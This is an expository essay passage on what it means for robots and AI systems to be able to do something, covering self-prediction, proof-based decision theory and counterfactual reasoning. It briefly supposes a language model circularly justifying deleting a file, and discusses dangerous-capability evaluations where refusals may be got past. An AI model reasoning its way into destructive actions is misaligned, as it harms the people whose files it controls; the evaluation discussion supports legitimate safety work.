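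Search can also make up for missing information. The robot in front of the three-digit safe can try every combination. At ten seconds each, all 1,000 take less than three hours. As long as the robot can tell when the door has opened, it knows this plan will work, so it can open the safe by the definition of Lespérance and colleagues, even without knowing the combination. If the lock freezes after three wrong attempts, the robot can't open the safe by that definition, although it still has a 3 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. Most of what real robots do falls between these two cases.

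### The lucky dart and the missed putt

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) that doing something once does not show that a person is able to do it. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life. His throw shows that hitting the bull was possible, but most people would not say he has the ability to hit it.

Kenny also points out that someone drawing a card from a shuffled, face-down pack can draw one that is red or black, but can't draw a red card on request, nor a black one. Ability therefore differs from possibility, because if it is possible for a card to be red or black, then it is possible for it to be red or possible for it to be black. The formulas for the safe explain the difference. The person drawing knows that some card in the pack is red, but there is no card that they know to be red.

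J. L. Austin made the opposite point about failure in his lecture "Ifs and Cans". A golfer misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have holed it on smoother grass. He also doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. Austin thinks the golfer may confirm his belief by holing the same putt again and again afterwards.

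Both cases suggest that ability has to do with how often an agent succeeds over many similar attempts. This is a problem for definitions that require a plan to work in every world compatible with what the agent knows. McCarthy and Hayes saw this when they tried to prove that someone could talk to a friend by looking up his number and dialling it. The page might be torn out, someone might have inked over the number, or the telephone system might be out of order. We could add a condition to exclude each of these, but there would always be more. They suggested adding a word like "normally" to the rules, so that a program that knew of nothing wrong could conclude that the call would probably succeed.

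A robot will often also need to know its probability of success. A 3% chance of opening a safe is worth taking if failure has no consequences, but probably not if it sets off an alarm. There is no single success rate at which a robot becomes able to do something, and a robot that stores only "can" or "can't" loses information it needs to choose well. This probability is hard to estimate, though. A robot that succeeds in nine trials out of ten could easily have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, even assuming the next attempt will be like the earlier ones.

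### Robots that estimate their own success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), by Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google, describes SayCan, an early system that combined a language model with such estimates. The robot had a set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. When someone asked for help, a language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step. A separate network, trained on the robot's experience, estimated from the current camera image how likely the robot was to succeed at each one. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product.

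Suppose someone has spilled a drink. With invented numbers, the language model might give "use the vacuum cleaner" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. If there is no vacuum cleaner in sight, the second network might estimate their chances of success at 0.05 and 0.8. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.24, so the robot looks for the sponge. The language model was trained on a lot of text about cleaning, but it has no information about what this robot can do in this kitchen. The second network supplies that information, which is similar to what Schwarz wanted his robot to learn about the labels on its motor commands.

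Many newer robots use a single network that turns images and instructions directly into movements, without a separate estimate of success for each skill. In *SAFE* (2025), Qiao Gu and colleagues trained a small detector on the internal activity of such networks during successful and failed attempts. The detector predicts whether an attempt in progress will fail, including on tasks it did not see in training. This can stop a robot before it drops a glass, but the prediction comes too late to help the robot decide whether to pick up the glass.

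A low score also doesn't explain *why* the robot should not do something. In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz address this with a robot that makes several separate checks before it accepts an instruction: whether it knows how to do the thing, whether it is physically able to, whether it is permitted to, whether this is a good time, and whether its role obliges it to obey the speaker. In one demonstration, a small robot standing on a table refused to walk forward because nothing would support it beyond the edge. When the person promised to catch it, it walked. The robot had been able to take the steps all along, and the promise removed the reason against taking them.

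Keeping the checks separate lets the owner see what to change. A robot that doesn't know how needs instructions, one with a broken wheel needs a repair, and one that lacks permission needs authorization. Otherwise, all three might say "I can't". But the checks are only as reliable as the robot's information about itself, and in systems built on language models that information is poor.

### Do language models know what they can do?

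McCarthy and Hayes expected machines to have an advantage here, because we can let a program inspect its entire memory, which can give it far better introspection than a person has. But a language model can't read the billions of numbers its abilities depend on, so when someone asks whether it can do a task, it has to estimate the answer as it would for any other question.

Early results were fairly encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question, before proposing an answer. The models did this well, and the skill partly transferred to new kinds of task, although their probabilities were less accurate there. But knowing an answer is different from being able to complete a piece of work.

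In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks. They switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it, since a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its prediction.

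Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't, which is a separate skill. A model that gave a 90% chance of success to every task it went on to solve and 80% to every task it failed would be badly overconfident, but its estimates would sort the tasks perfectly, and it could avoid all its failures by accepting only tasks above 85%. Larger and newer models were generally no better at either skill, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to sort the tasks better.

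Barkan and colleagues' second experiment gave the predictions consequences. A model received nine offers of work in a row and could see all its earlier offers, decisions and results. If it accepted an offer, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and they ran 512 of these sequences.

If the chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. A model that estimates its chance at 80% would calculate an expected profit of 60 cents. But the true average is 50%, so accepting every offer has an expected profit of zero, the same as declining every offer. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would accept half the offers and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over the nine.

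GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates as the failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose even though it did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.5 and other Claude Sonnet models also earned considerably more with experience. But every model kept predicting a success rate above 50% after failing about half the time.

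Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were consistent with maximizing expected utility, given the probabilities they stated. But some models turned down offers that looked profitable by their own estimates, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. These models may instead have learned to discount their estimates without changing the numbers they reported, which would lead to the same decisions. In either case, the error is in what the model believes it can do, since its choices make sense given those beliefs.

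The third experiment used longer tasks. Ten models worked on 500 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. For most models, the estimates did not improve as they worked, even with more information about the problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their answer than they had been at the first step. The models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

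Part of the measured overconfidence could come from faulty tests, because a model that predicts success and writes a correct program looks overconfident if the benchmark wrongly rejects the program. Faulty tests would not easily explain why overconfidence grew during the task. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues warn that self-prediction could improve quickly. People are not necessarily better at predicting their own results. Barkan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Cash and colleagues, in which language models predicted their results on trivia questions and drawings about as accurately as people did, or more accurately.

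*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a different kind of test, in which models had to predict things about their own answers, such as whether they would refuse a request or find a question difficult. Even the most capable models struggled. When the models were asked to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, nearly all of them wrote factual questions to which they clearly knew the answers.

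As the safe with the 600-digit number shows, a model can write a question and its answer without being able to work out that answer later. With a calculator, it could choose two large primes, multiply them and ask for the factors of the product. Later, without its notes, it would have no practical way to find them. To write such a question, a model has to recognize that it can check a solution without being able to find one.

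### When an evaluator cannot find a way

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities can also fail to find a way that exists. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 20 times to break into a well-defended computer network, and it fails each time. If the attempts are independent and alike, these failures are compatible with a success rate of about one in seven. The evaluator has also learned only how the model performs with one set of instructions and tools, in the time allowed. Someone with better instructions, or with the resources to train the model further, might get it to succeed.

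In McCarthy and Hayes's terms, the test shows what the system's ordinary problem-solving finds. The evaluator also wants to know whether there is *any* way to get the system to produce the result. One success proves that there is, though as with Kenny's darts player, it may be little evidence of how often the system would succeed. The question stays open after any number of failures, because there are always methods that nobody has tried.

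OpenAI was in this position in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI said on 7 August it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

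The August statement is about OpenAI's knowledge as much as about Astra. An evaluator needs a demonstration or other good evidence to say "we know that it can", and an argument covering every method anyone might use to say "we know that it can't". "We cannot rule it out" covers everything in between. Taken literally, that phrase applies to a great many models, so it is useful only alongside evidence that the ability is likely enough to justify precautions. An evaluator therefore has to set that threshold, just as the robot at the safe has to decide whether three attempts are worth the risk of an alarm.

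An evaluator learns even less from a refusal than from a failure. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the publicly released version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. In Briggs and Scheutz's terms, this is a check on permission, and it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge or ability to do what it refuses. Someone planning to use the released model can treat a refused request as one it can't carry out, but an evaluator has to consider what the model could do if somebody got past the refusal.

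## When the robot can predict its own choice

McCarthy let a robot treat its alternatives as open partly because a robot that is still deciding does not know what it will do. But the vacuuming robot's program is short, and an engineer could give the robot a copy of it. Before reaching the end of a course, the robot could run the copy on its current map and battery reading and learn that it is going to finish the hallway. If only ignorance kept the charger on its list of alternatives, this prediction would remove it, even though the wheels, floor and battery had not changed.

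### The robot beside the bomb

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, thought self-prediction could get a robot into trouble even if the prediction was reasonable. In a post in AIList Digest (1988), an AI newsletter sent by email, he imagined a robot, R, watching another robot, C, wander up to a bomb. R cares about other robots, but it knows that C understands bombs and has plenty of time to get away. R predicts that C will save itself, so it sensibly decides to do nothing.

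Now suppose R notices that it is itself standing next to a bomb. It knows that R understands bombs and has plenty of time, so it predicts that R will save itself and decides to do nothing. It will then still be there when the bomb goes off. The prediction depended on R making a decision, but R used it as a reason not to make one.

An ordinary robot that knows nothing about bombs could also make this mistake. Suppose the vacuuming robot learns to forecast its battery level from its own logs. It has always recharged in time, so it forecasts 60% for this evening. If its planner skips recharging because of this forecast, the battery will run out. The forecast was accurate only as long as the planner didn't use it to decide whether to recharge.

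McDermott's solution is to exempt the robot's current decision from causal prediction. A reply in another issue of AIList Digest quotes him as saying that the robot must flag the symbol for itself as "a singularity with respect to causality". He returned to the idea in his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001). A robot perceives something, makes a tentative prediction, and changes its plans because of it. A complete model of this process would have to include the prediction, which would have to include the change of plans, and so on without end.

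McDermott sometimes goes further and writes that a deciding agent must think of itself as outside the causal order. That sounds like the false belief McCarthy and Hayes wanted to keep out of their program. But a robot can leave its next action blank in its model without storing the sentence "my next action has no cause". When Andrew Gelsey pointed out that a robot might choose how hard to hit a billiard ball by solving an equation, McDermott replied that the force is then the independent variable. Treating the force that way doesn't commit the robot to any view about where its decisions come from. McDermott also thought that a robot can examine all the causes of a decision once it has made it, just as it would examine the causes of anyone else's.

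His simplest example of a system with some free will is a program that schedules shipments in a warehouse. It receives the other agents' shipments as fixed timetables and selects its own, which he calls rudimentary free will. The program would have full-blown free will if it also distinguished boxes that someone else is going to move from boxes whose movements depend on its own decisions.

David Sher objected in AIList Digest that planning often requires predictions about oneself. A chess player thinks, "if he moves there, I will reply here". McDermott answered that the player can treat the reply as part of a strategy he is choosing now, or predict it as he would predict another person's move. A robot can likewise simulate, in any amount of detail, the decision it will make next Tuesday. But it can't usefully simulate the decision it is making now, because the simulation would have to begin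 by simulating its own beginning. When Tuesday comes, the earlier simulation doesn't bind the robot, which now has the simulation's result, information its simulated self lacked.

Sher suggested that we feel free when our models of ourselves make wrong predictions. McDermott rejected this, writing that "free will is not due to ignorance". He imagined a robot with such a routine life that it often knows both its own program and everything its sensors are about to report. It could work out its decisions in advance to save time, but someone or something would still have to do the comparing. This point defends the robot's wide "can" better than the argument from ignorance does. The robot should compare its alternatives because the comparison is one of the causes of what it does. Hobart gave Eddington the same answer about smoking.

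### Knowing what you will do and knowing what is best

Some machines can't receive a correct prediction of their own behaviour. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that reads any prediction about its next turn and then turns the other way. The engineer can work out privately which way it will turn, but any prediction she shows it will be wrong. This doesn't help the argument from ignorance much, because few robots have any reason to act against predictions.

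*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* tries to find a more general limit in the halting problem. No single method can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish, so no single method can predict the output of every possible decision algorithm. But this limit doesn't apply to the vacuuming robot's program, which just compares two scores and stops.

In a discussion of Salamon's puzzle about why a machine should list actions it won't take, one participant suggested that an agent calculates consequences only because it doesn't know what it will do, and that if it knew, it would simply go ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, replied that the agent must be ignorant of which action is best, rather than of which action it will take. If an agent does whatever it believes it is going to do, someone can make it shoot itself by telling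 it that it is about to.

The trouble with "do what you predict you will do" is that every action satisfies it. A calculator that displays whatever it is about to display for 2 + 2 could show 5 as easily as 4. The imitation version of the chess network also picks its move by prediction, but it avoids this problem because it predicts what Stockfish would play. If engineers trained it only on its own games, nothing in the training would correct a bad move that it already made often.

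A robot's prediction about its own choice can still contain information about which option is best. If the robot ran a copy of its program an hour ago and nothing has changed, the prediction that it will finish the hallway comes from a real comparison of the two scores. The robot can act on that prediction as it would on a stored decision. If the prediction comes from a visitor's joke, acting on it is a mistake, even though doing so makes the prediction true. A robot that uses predictions about itself needs to know where they came from.

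### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The philosopher Isaac Levi took a stricter view, with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. He held that people can't coherently assign probabilities to their own choices while they are deciding. Suppose a woman does assign them, is certain that she will choose rationally, and has worked out that one option is best. She must then give every other option a probability of zero. Levi thought that an option she is certain not to take is not an option at all, so she would have nothing left to choose between.

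Another contributor to AIList Digest, Greg Lee, recalled an imaginary being in the writings of the chess champion Emanuel Lasker that fits this description. It is so advanced that it recognizes and rejects every action that isn't optimal, and has therefore lost its free will. By McCarthy's theory it still has free will, because it has to compare the actions in order to reject them.

Levi's other main argument concerns bets. We can often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which she would bet on it. But suppose the robot slightly prefers finishing the hallway, and someone offers it $10 if it goes to the charger instead. The robot can win the bet by going to the charger, so the odds it accepts depend on what it will do for money and don't measure what it expected to do before the offer.

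Alan Hájek objects in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that people can and do have probabilities for the acts they are deliberating about. A diner might be 90% sure she will order her usual soup and still read the menu, since the other dishes remain possible. The argument about bets seems to show only that measuring such a probability can change it, just as checking a tyre's pressure lets out some air even though the tyre had a pressure before the check.

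Your predictions about yourself may even be relevant to your choice. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* uses a case in which you are in Damascus and Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If you are 80% sure that you will stay, and the book is reliable, Death will probably be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. But the more confident you become that you will flee, the better staying looks.

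This instability is a problem for causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. Levi's thesis would rule out the calculation, because a person who was still deciding would have no 80% figure to use in it. But the person would then have to ignore good evidence about where Death will be. A weaker rule is enough to prevent R's mistake with the bomb. Under this rule, a robot may predict its own choice and even use the prediction as evidence, but not as a substitute for choosing.

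### "Could" as a proof

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent and a world that are both deterministic programs. `agent()` returns a number that stands for an action, and `world()` runs `agent()` and returns the payoff. The agent has the source code of both, so it has complete information from the start.

His example is Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000, and another contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the second box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and otherwise has left it empty. In the program, 1 means taking only the second box and 2 means taking both:

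```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

This predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's own program. The agent searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U". It picks the proved statement with the highest U and returns the matching A. Here it can easily prove that returning 1 implies $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies $1,000, so it returns 1.

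One of those two statements assumes something false, since the agent doesn't return 2. In ordinary logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So if the agent could prove that it won't return 2, it could also prove that returning 2 implies a billion dollars, and its method would seem to fail.

Slepnev shows that this can't happen as long as the agent's mathematics is consistent. Suppose the agent found a proof that it won't return 2, with enough room left in its search for the next step. It would then prove that returning 2 implies an enormous payoff and return 2 to get it, which contradicts the first proof. So the agent never finds that an alternative is impossible, even though it has its own code and as much computing time as it needs.

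The agent can't use this reasoning itself to conclude that it won't return 2, even though it has proved that 1 pays a million and 2 pays a thousand, and can read in its code that it takes the highest payoff it finds. According to the discussion under Slepnev's post, it would also need to know that it won't find another proof with a higher payoff for 2. That depends on the agent's mathematics being consistent, and Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

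In many worlds, this machinery adds little to McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can". We could replace every call to `agent()` in the world program with a fixed number, run the program once for each number, and choose the best result. This is the same as cutting the robot's output wires. Slepnev admitted this in the discussion but pointed out that the world might instead contain a differently written program, `agent2()`, that always returns the same answer as `agent()`. His agent could prove that the two match, whereas someone replacing the calls by hand might miss it. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) makes the related point that the world program has no inputs, so nothing in it marks where the agent has influence, and the agent has to discover this.

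Slepnev's method works only for an agent's reasoning about itself. If agent A knows agent B's code, A may prove what B will do. A can then prove any statement of the form "if B does something else, X follows", because the "if" part is false. B never makes that part true, because B isn't the one searching for the proofs.

Even for the agent itself, the method guarantees only the statement it acts on. Another contributor to the discussion imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Someone tells the agent that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent believes both statements, takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1. An adviser can therefore lead an agent to a much worse payoff by telling it only true statements.

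### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can do this to itself. In a version that Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Decision Theory*, discuss, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. A is the bill it takes and U is what it gets:

```
A:  search for a proof of "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, take 5
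    otherwise, take 10

U:  5 if A = 5, and 10 if A = 10
```

It looks impossible for this agent to get the answer wrong. But consider the following sentence, which we can call S:

```
S:  (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)
```

Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, because the agent took 5 and got 5. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take 10, and an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if the agent can find a proof of S, S is true.

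This isn't yet a proof of S, but it is dangerous, even though one would expect anything with a proof to be true. The danger comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 for formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence, of a kind Gödel had shown how to build. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true".

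1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. From this and L, it can prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
2. We are assuming that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". So if L is provable, S is true.
3. But that is exactly what L claims, so we have just proved L.
4. Since L is provable, S follows by line 2.

The agent can read its own code, so it can follow the argument about the two bills and prove that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove S. If its search is long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical mistake, and everything it proved is true.

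Slepnev's original agent would take the $10 here. It collects every statement it can prove within its limit and acts on the one with the highest payoff. One is that taking 10 implies getting 10, which follows directly from the definition of U. The statement it acts on always comes true, so it must end up with at least $10. But this works only if the search is long enough to find the straightforward proof. In a complicated world, that proof might be very long, and an agent that stopped at the first convincing comparison could find a misleading one sooner.

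### What it costs to block the proof

One repair is to leave the agent's decision rule out of the axioms it reasons from. The agent could prove S only because it knew that it takes the $5 whenever it finds such a proof. If its axioms describe the payoffs but leave A as an unknown that is either 5 or 10, it can still prove that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10, but it can't prove S. Nesov argued for something like this in the discussion of Slepnev's post, saying that the rule that turns arguments into actions should not be part of the theory the agent uses to find the arguments. This is close to McDermott's exemption. The drawback is that the agent can't use facts about itself. If it can't reason from its own code, it can't work out that another robot in the warehouse is running the same code and will therefore turn left when it does.

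Another repair has the agent take any action that it can prove it won't take. People who work on these problems call this playing chicken with the universe. Before it compares payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10. Taking the $10 would contradict the proof, so no such proof can exist if the agent's mathematics is consistent. This also rules out S, because S together with the definition of U implies that the agent doesn't take the $10.

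The rule would be alarming in a real robot. If a programming error let the robot prove that it won't drive down the stairs, the rule would make it drive down them. The rule also has a theoretical problem, which Demski described in 2019 as Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and the agent's mathematics is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its chicken rule overrode the comparison of payoffs, or if it had also proved that crossing leads to something better. Either way, its mathematics would contain a contradiction, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing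 leads to an explosion. It stays where it is, although its mathematics is consistent and the troll would have let it cross.

A causal cut, like the one in McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can", is much simpler. If the agent intervenes on its own output, it finds that choosing 5 yields $5 and choosing 10 yields $10, and no proof about its own behaviour can interfere. The cut can go wrong when something else in the world depends on the same program. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that cuts only its own output wire leaves the prediction as it was, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. It ends up with $1,000, while Slepnev's agent gets $1 million. Causal decision theorists, including Kocurek, still think taking both boxes is right, because the agent can't change what is already in the second box.

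Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, places the hypothetical change further back, in the algorithm that produces the act. The agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output, which would change the prediction as well as the act. It therefore takes only the second box, and it stays in Damascus, since Death's book would be right either way and staying at least allows a peaceful evening. But it also takes only one box when both are transparent and it can see the million dollars in one and the thousand in the other. Kocurek calls this highly counterintuitive, though Yudkowsky and Soares defend it.

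The theory also has to make sense of suppositions that are mathematically impossible. If a certain function gives 10 in this situation, then "this function gives 5" is false in the same way as 7 + 5 = 13. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't have a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. There are established methods for discovering what causes what, but none for discovering what depends on the output of a mathematical function.

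Kocurek thinks that most agents don't need such a theory. Even if a particular function may be unable to give 5, an agent can suppose that its algorithm, whichever it is, gives 5, because it might have been running a different algorithm. The impossible supposition matters only to an agent that is certain which function it runs and stays certain even while supposing a different output. People almost never have this certainty, but an AI system with access to its own source code might. For such systems, he suggests treating the supposition as a change in what the function's name means. He would still need a way to choose a few sensible reinterpretations from a vast number, and he doesn't claim to have a complete theory.

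### Which robots have to worry

The vacuuming robot can make the mistake about the bomb, and so can any machine whose forecasts include its own behaviour. Ordinary engineering can fix this. The robot's model should predict the battery level separately for each action it might take, and its planner should not use forecasts that already assume one. The robot might still need some experience of actions it rarely takes, since its logs don't record what happens when it fails to recharge. Engineers can provide that experience through a simulator or occasional experiments in which failure would do little harm.

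The five-and-ten problem requires much more, because the agent must have an exact description of its own program, search for proofs about what that program does, and base its choice on them. Household robots and language models don't work this way. A language model could still make a less formal version of the mistake. It might reason that it is a careful system and would only delete a file for a good reason, so deleting this one must be a good idea. That argument is circular in the same way, even though it involves no theorem, but the model can avoid it by looking at what is in the file.

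Copies and near-copies are a more realistic difficulty, because a company can run the same software in thousands of robots. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, studies idealized learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. These agents start out uncertain about themselves, so they don't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible. Predicting themselves also helps them reason about agents with similar algorithms, and they can cooperate in ways that agents that leave themselves out of their models can't.

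An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copies also has to avoid the mistake of the robot that stays away from its charger to keep its battery full. A battery meter prevents this mistake, because once the robot has read the meter, its decision to recharge is no further evidence of how full the battery is. The robot has no similar way to check what another robot is about to decide, so its own choice may be the best evidence it has.

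## What "could have" is good for

Once the vacuuming robot has finished the hallway, it can no longer choose to go back to its charger instead. McCarthy thought that lost alternatives like this matter less to a robot than those still open to it. In his letter to Perlis, he gave only one use for "could have", which is to help the robot do better next time. He and Hayes had described that use fifteen years earlier with the sentence "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit".

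To evaluate this sentence, McCarthy and Hayes take the state of the world yesterday, cut the speaker's outputs and send the signals for striking the match in their place. There is then a definite answer to whether the match lights, which depends on things like whether it was wet. They thought a reasoning program would need such sentences to learn from its mistakes. After concluding that a certain action would have succeeded, it would change its procedures to produce that action in similar cases.

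A match that was wet yesterday may be dry today, so "it would have lit" can be false while "it will light" is true of the same match. A robot can learn from what would have happened yesterday only if some of yesterday's conditions are likely to come up again.

### Accidents that did not happen

McCarthy was not always sure that AI needed counterfactuals. In his notes *The AI Uses of Counterfactuals* (1985), he takes an example from the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg, "If I had some oars, I'd be able to cross the river". A program that only has to plan could use "If I get some oars, I'll be able to cross the river" instead. McCarthy also suspected that much of what people do with counterfactuals is of little use to a machine, because people spend a lot of time on vain wishes and regrets. His example is someone who wishes he had learned quantum mechanics as a student instead of wasting time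 on politics.

The same notes contain a more promising case, a driver who beats a train to a level crossing. If another train had been coming on the other track, he would have died. Thinking about this can teach the driver more than he would learn from what actually happened. Five years later, in the draft *Counterfactuals for the Practical Man*, McCarthy (1990) lists learning from experience as the first use of counterfactuals and says that we clearly want computer programs to do it too.

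He and his colleague Tom Costello turned this idea into a theory in *Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy, 1999). They argue that counterfactuals let a reasoner learn from an experience that, as McCarthy later put it, "you didn't quite have and would rather not have". In their example, a driver safely passes another car near the top of a hill. Someone then tells him that if a car had come over the hill at that moment, there would have been a head-on collision. If he believes this, he will be more careful in future, as he would be after surviving a real one.

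The driver would learn much more slowly from his own record. Suppose passing there puts him on the wrong side of the road for six seconds, and an oncoming car appears about once every ten minutes. Each pass then has roughly a 1% chance of ending in a collision. A driver who passes there fifty times has about a 60% chance of never having a collision, and if he has none and judges only by his own experience, he will think it is safe.

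Road-safety researchers study near-crashes for the same reason. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (Yamada and Kuroki, 2019) explains that the widely accepted measure since 1977 has been the risk of a collision if the driver had not changed course. This measure is counterfactual, but Yamada and Kuroki criticize researchers for not applying the full methods of counterfactual analysis to it, and they propose one that uses them.

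The sentence about the hill is not strictly a "could have", because it changes the traffic and keeps the driver's action the same. The driver had no power to make a car appear, though he could have waited. So even the one use McCarthy gave for "could have" also requires counterfactuals about things outside the agent's control.

### Which counterfactuals are useful?

Costello and McCarthy call a counterfactual useful if believing it can affect behaviour. The counterfactual about the hill leads to the non-counterfactual conclusion that passing in those conditions is unsafe. They contrast it with "If Caesar was in charge in Korea, he would have used catapults", which is unlikely to change what anyone does.

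Pearl, who reviewed Costello and McCarthy's paper, objected that all true counterfactuals are useful because they express the same knowledge as scientific laws. Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. His favourite example was a firing squad, where the prisoner would still have died if one rifleman had not fired, because another did. Costello and McCarthy replied that this counterfactual was probably useless in most Americans' daily lives, and put the probability at 0.8 or more.

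Pearl also asked the harder question of what a counterfactual should hold fixed. In Costello and McCarthy's simplest cases, a situation is a list of components, and we change one and leave the rest alone. For the driver, the list might contain the position and speed of each car. But if it also contained "everyone got home safely", holding that fixed would rule out the collision. Pearl holds fixed the mechanisms by which some things determine others, and lets the consequences change. Costello and McCarthy conceded that their theory does not explain where the list comes from.

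### A late delivery

Pearl breaks the evaluation of a counterfactual into three steps. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B. Heavy traffic delays both routes on 30% of days. On the other days, route A is late 10% of the time and route B is never late. The traffic on one day has no connection with the traffic on the next. In 100 typical days, the robot would find:

| Kind of day | Number of days | Route A | Route B |
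|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 30 | Late | Late |
| Light traffic, but something holds up route A | 7 | Late | On time |
| Light traffic and nothing in the way | 63 | On time | On time |

Today the robot took route A and was late. To find out whether route B would have been on time, it can go through Pearl's steps:

1. *Abduction* means inferring the hidden conditions from what happened. Since the robot was late, today was one of the 30 + 7 = 37 bad days for route A.
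2. *Action* means changing what the robot did. It supposes that it took route B, and leaves the traffic as it was.
3. *Prediction* means working out the result. Route B is on time on 7 of those 37 days, so the answer is 7/37, or about 19%.

When planning for tomorrow, the robot skips the first step, because today's delay isn't evidence about tomorrow's traffic. Route B has a 70% chance of being on time, compared with 63% for route A, so the robot should take route B tomorrow, even though it probably would not have helped today.

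The robot could easily confuse these two numbers. If it took 19% as its forecast for route B, it would stay on route A, which is worse. If it used 70% to judge today's decision, it would attribute the delay to its choice of route when traffic was the more likely cause.

*Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, a conference tutorial (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), uses a starker medical example. A treatment prevents blindness in 99% of patients, but it blinds the 1% who have a rare condition, and those patients would have kept their sight without it. If a treated patient goes blind, the doctor can infer that the patient had the condition and would certainly have been better off without the treatment. The next patient should still get it, because her chance of going blind is 1% with the treatment and 99% without.

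These differences depend on hidden conditions that don't carry over from one day to the next. Suppose 30% of days still have heavy traffic, but a heavy day follows another heavy day 80% of the time. After today's delay, the chance that route B will be on time tomorrow drops from 70% to about 34%, and the robot might do better to set off early. If a robot has a jammed wheel, "a new wheel would have helped" and "a new wheel will help" are nearly equally likely to be true, because the wheel is still jammed. In such cases, the robot has to work out what went wrong today before it can plan for tomorrow.

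### What each question requires

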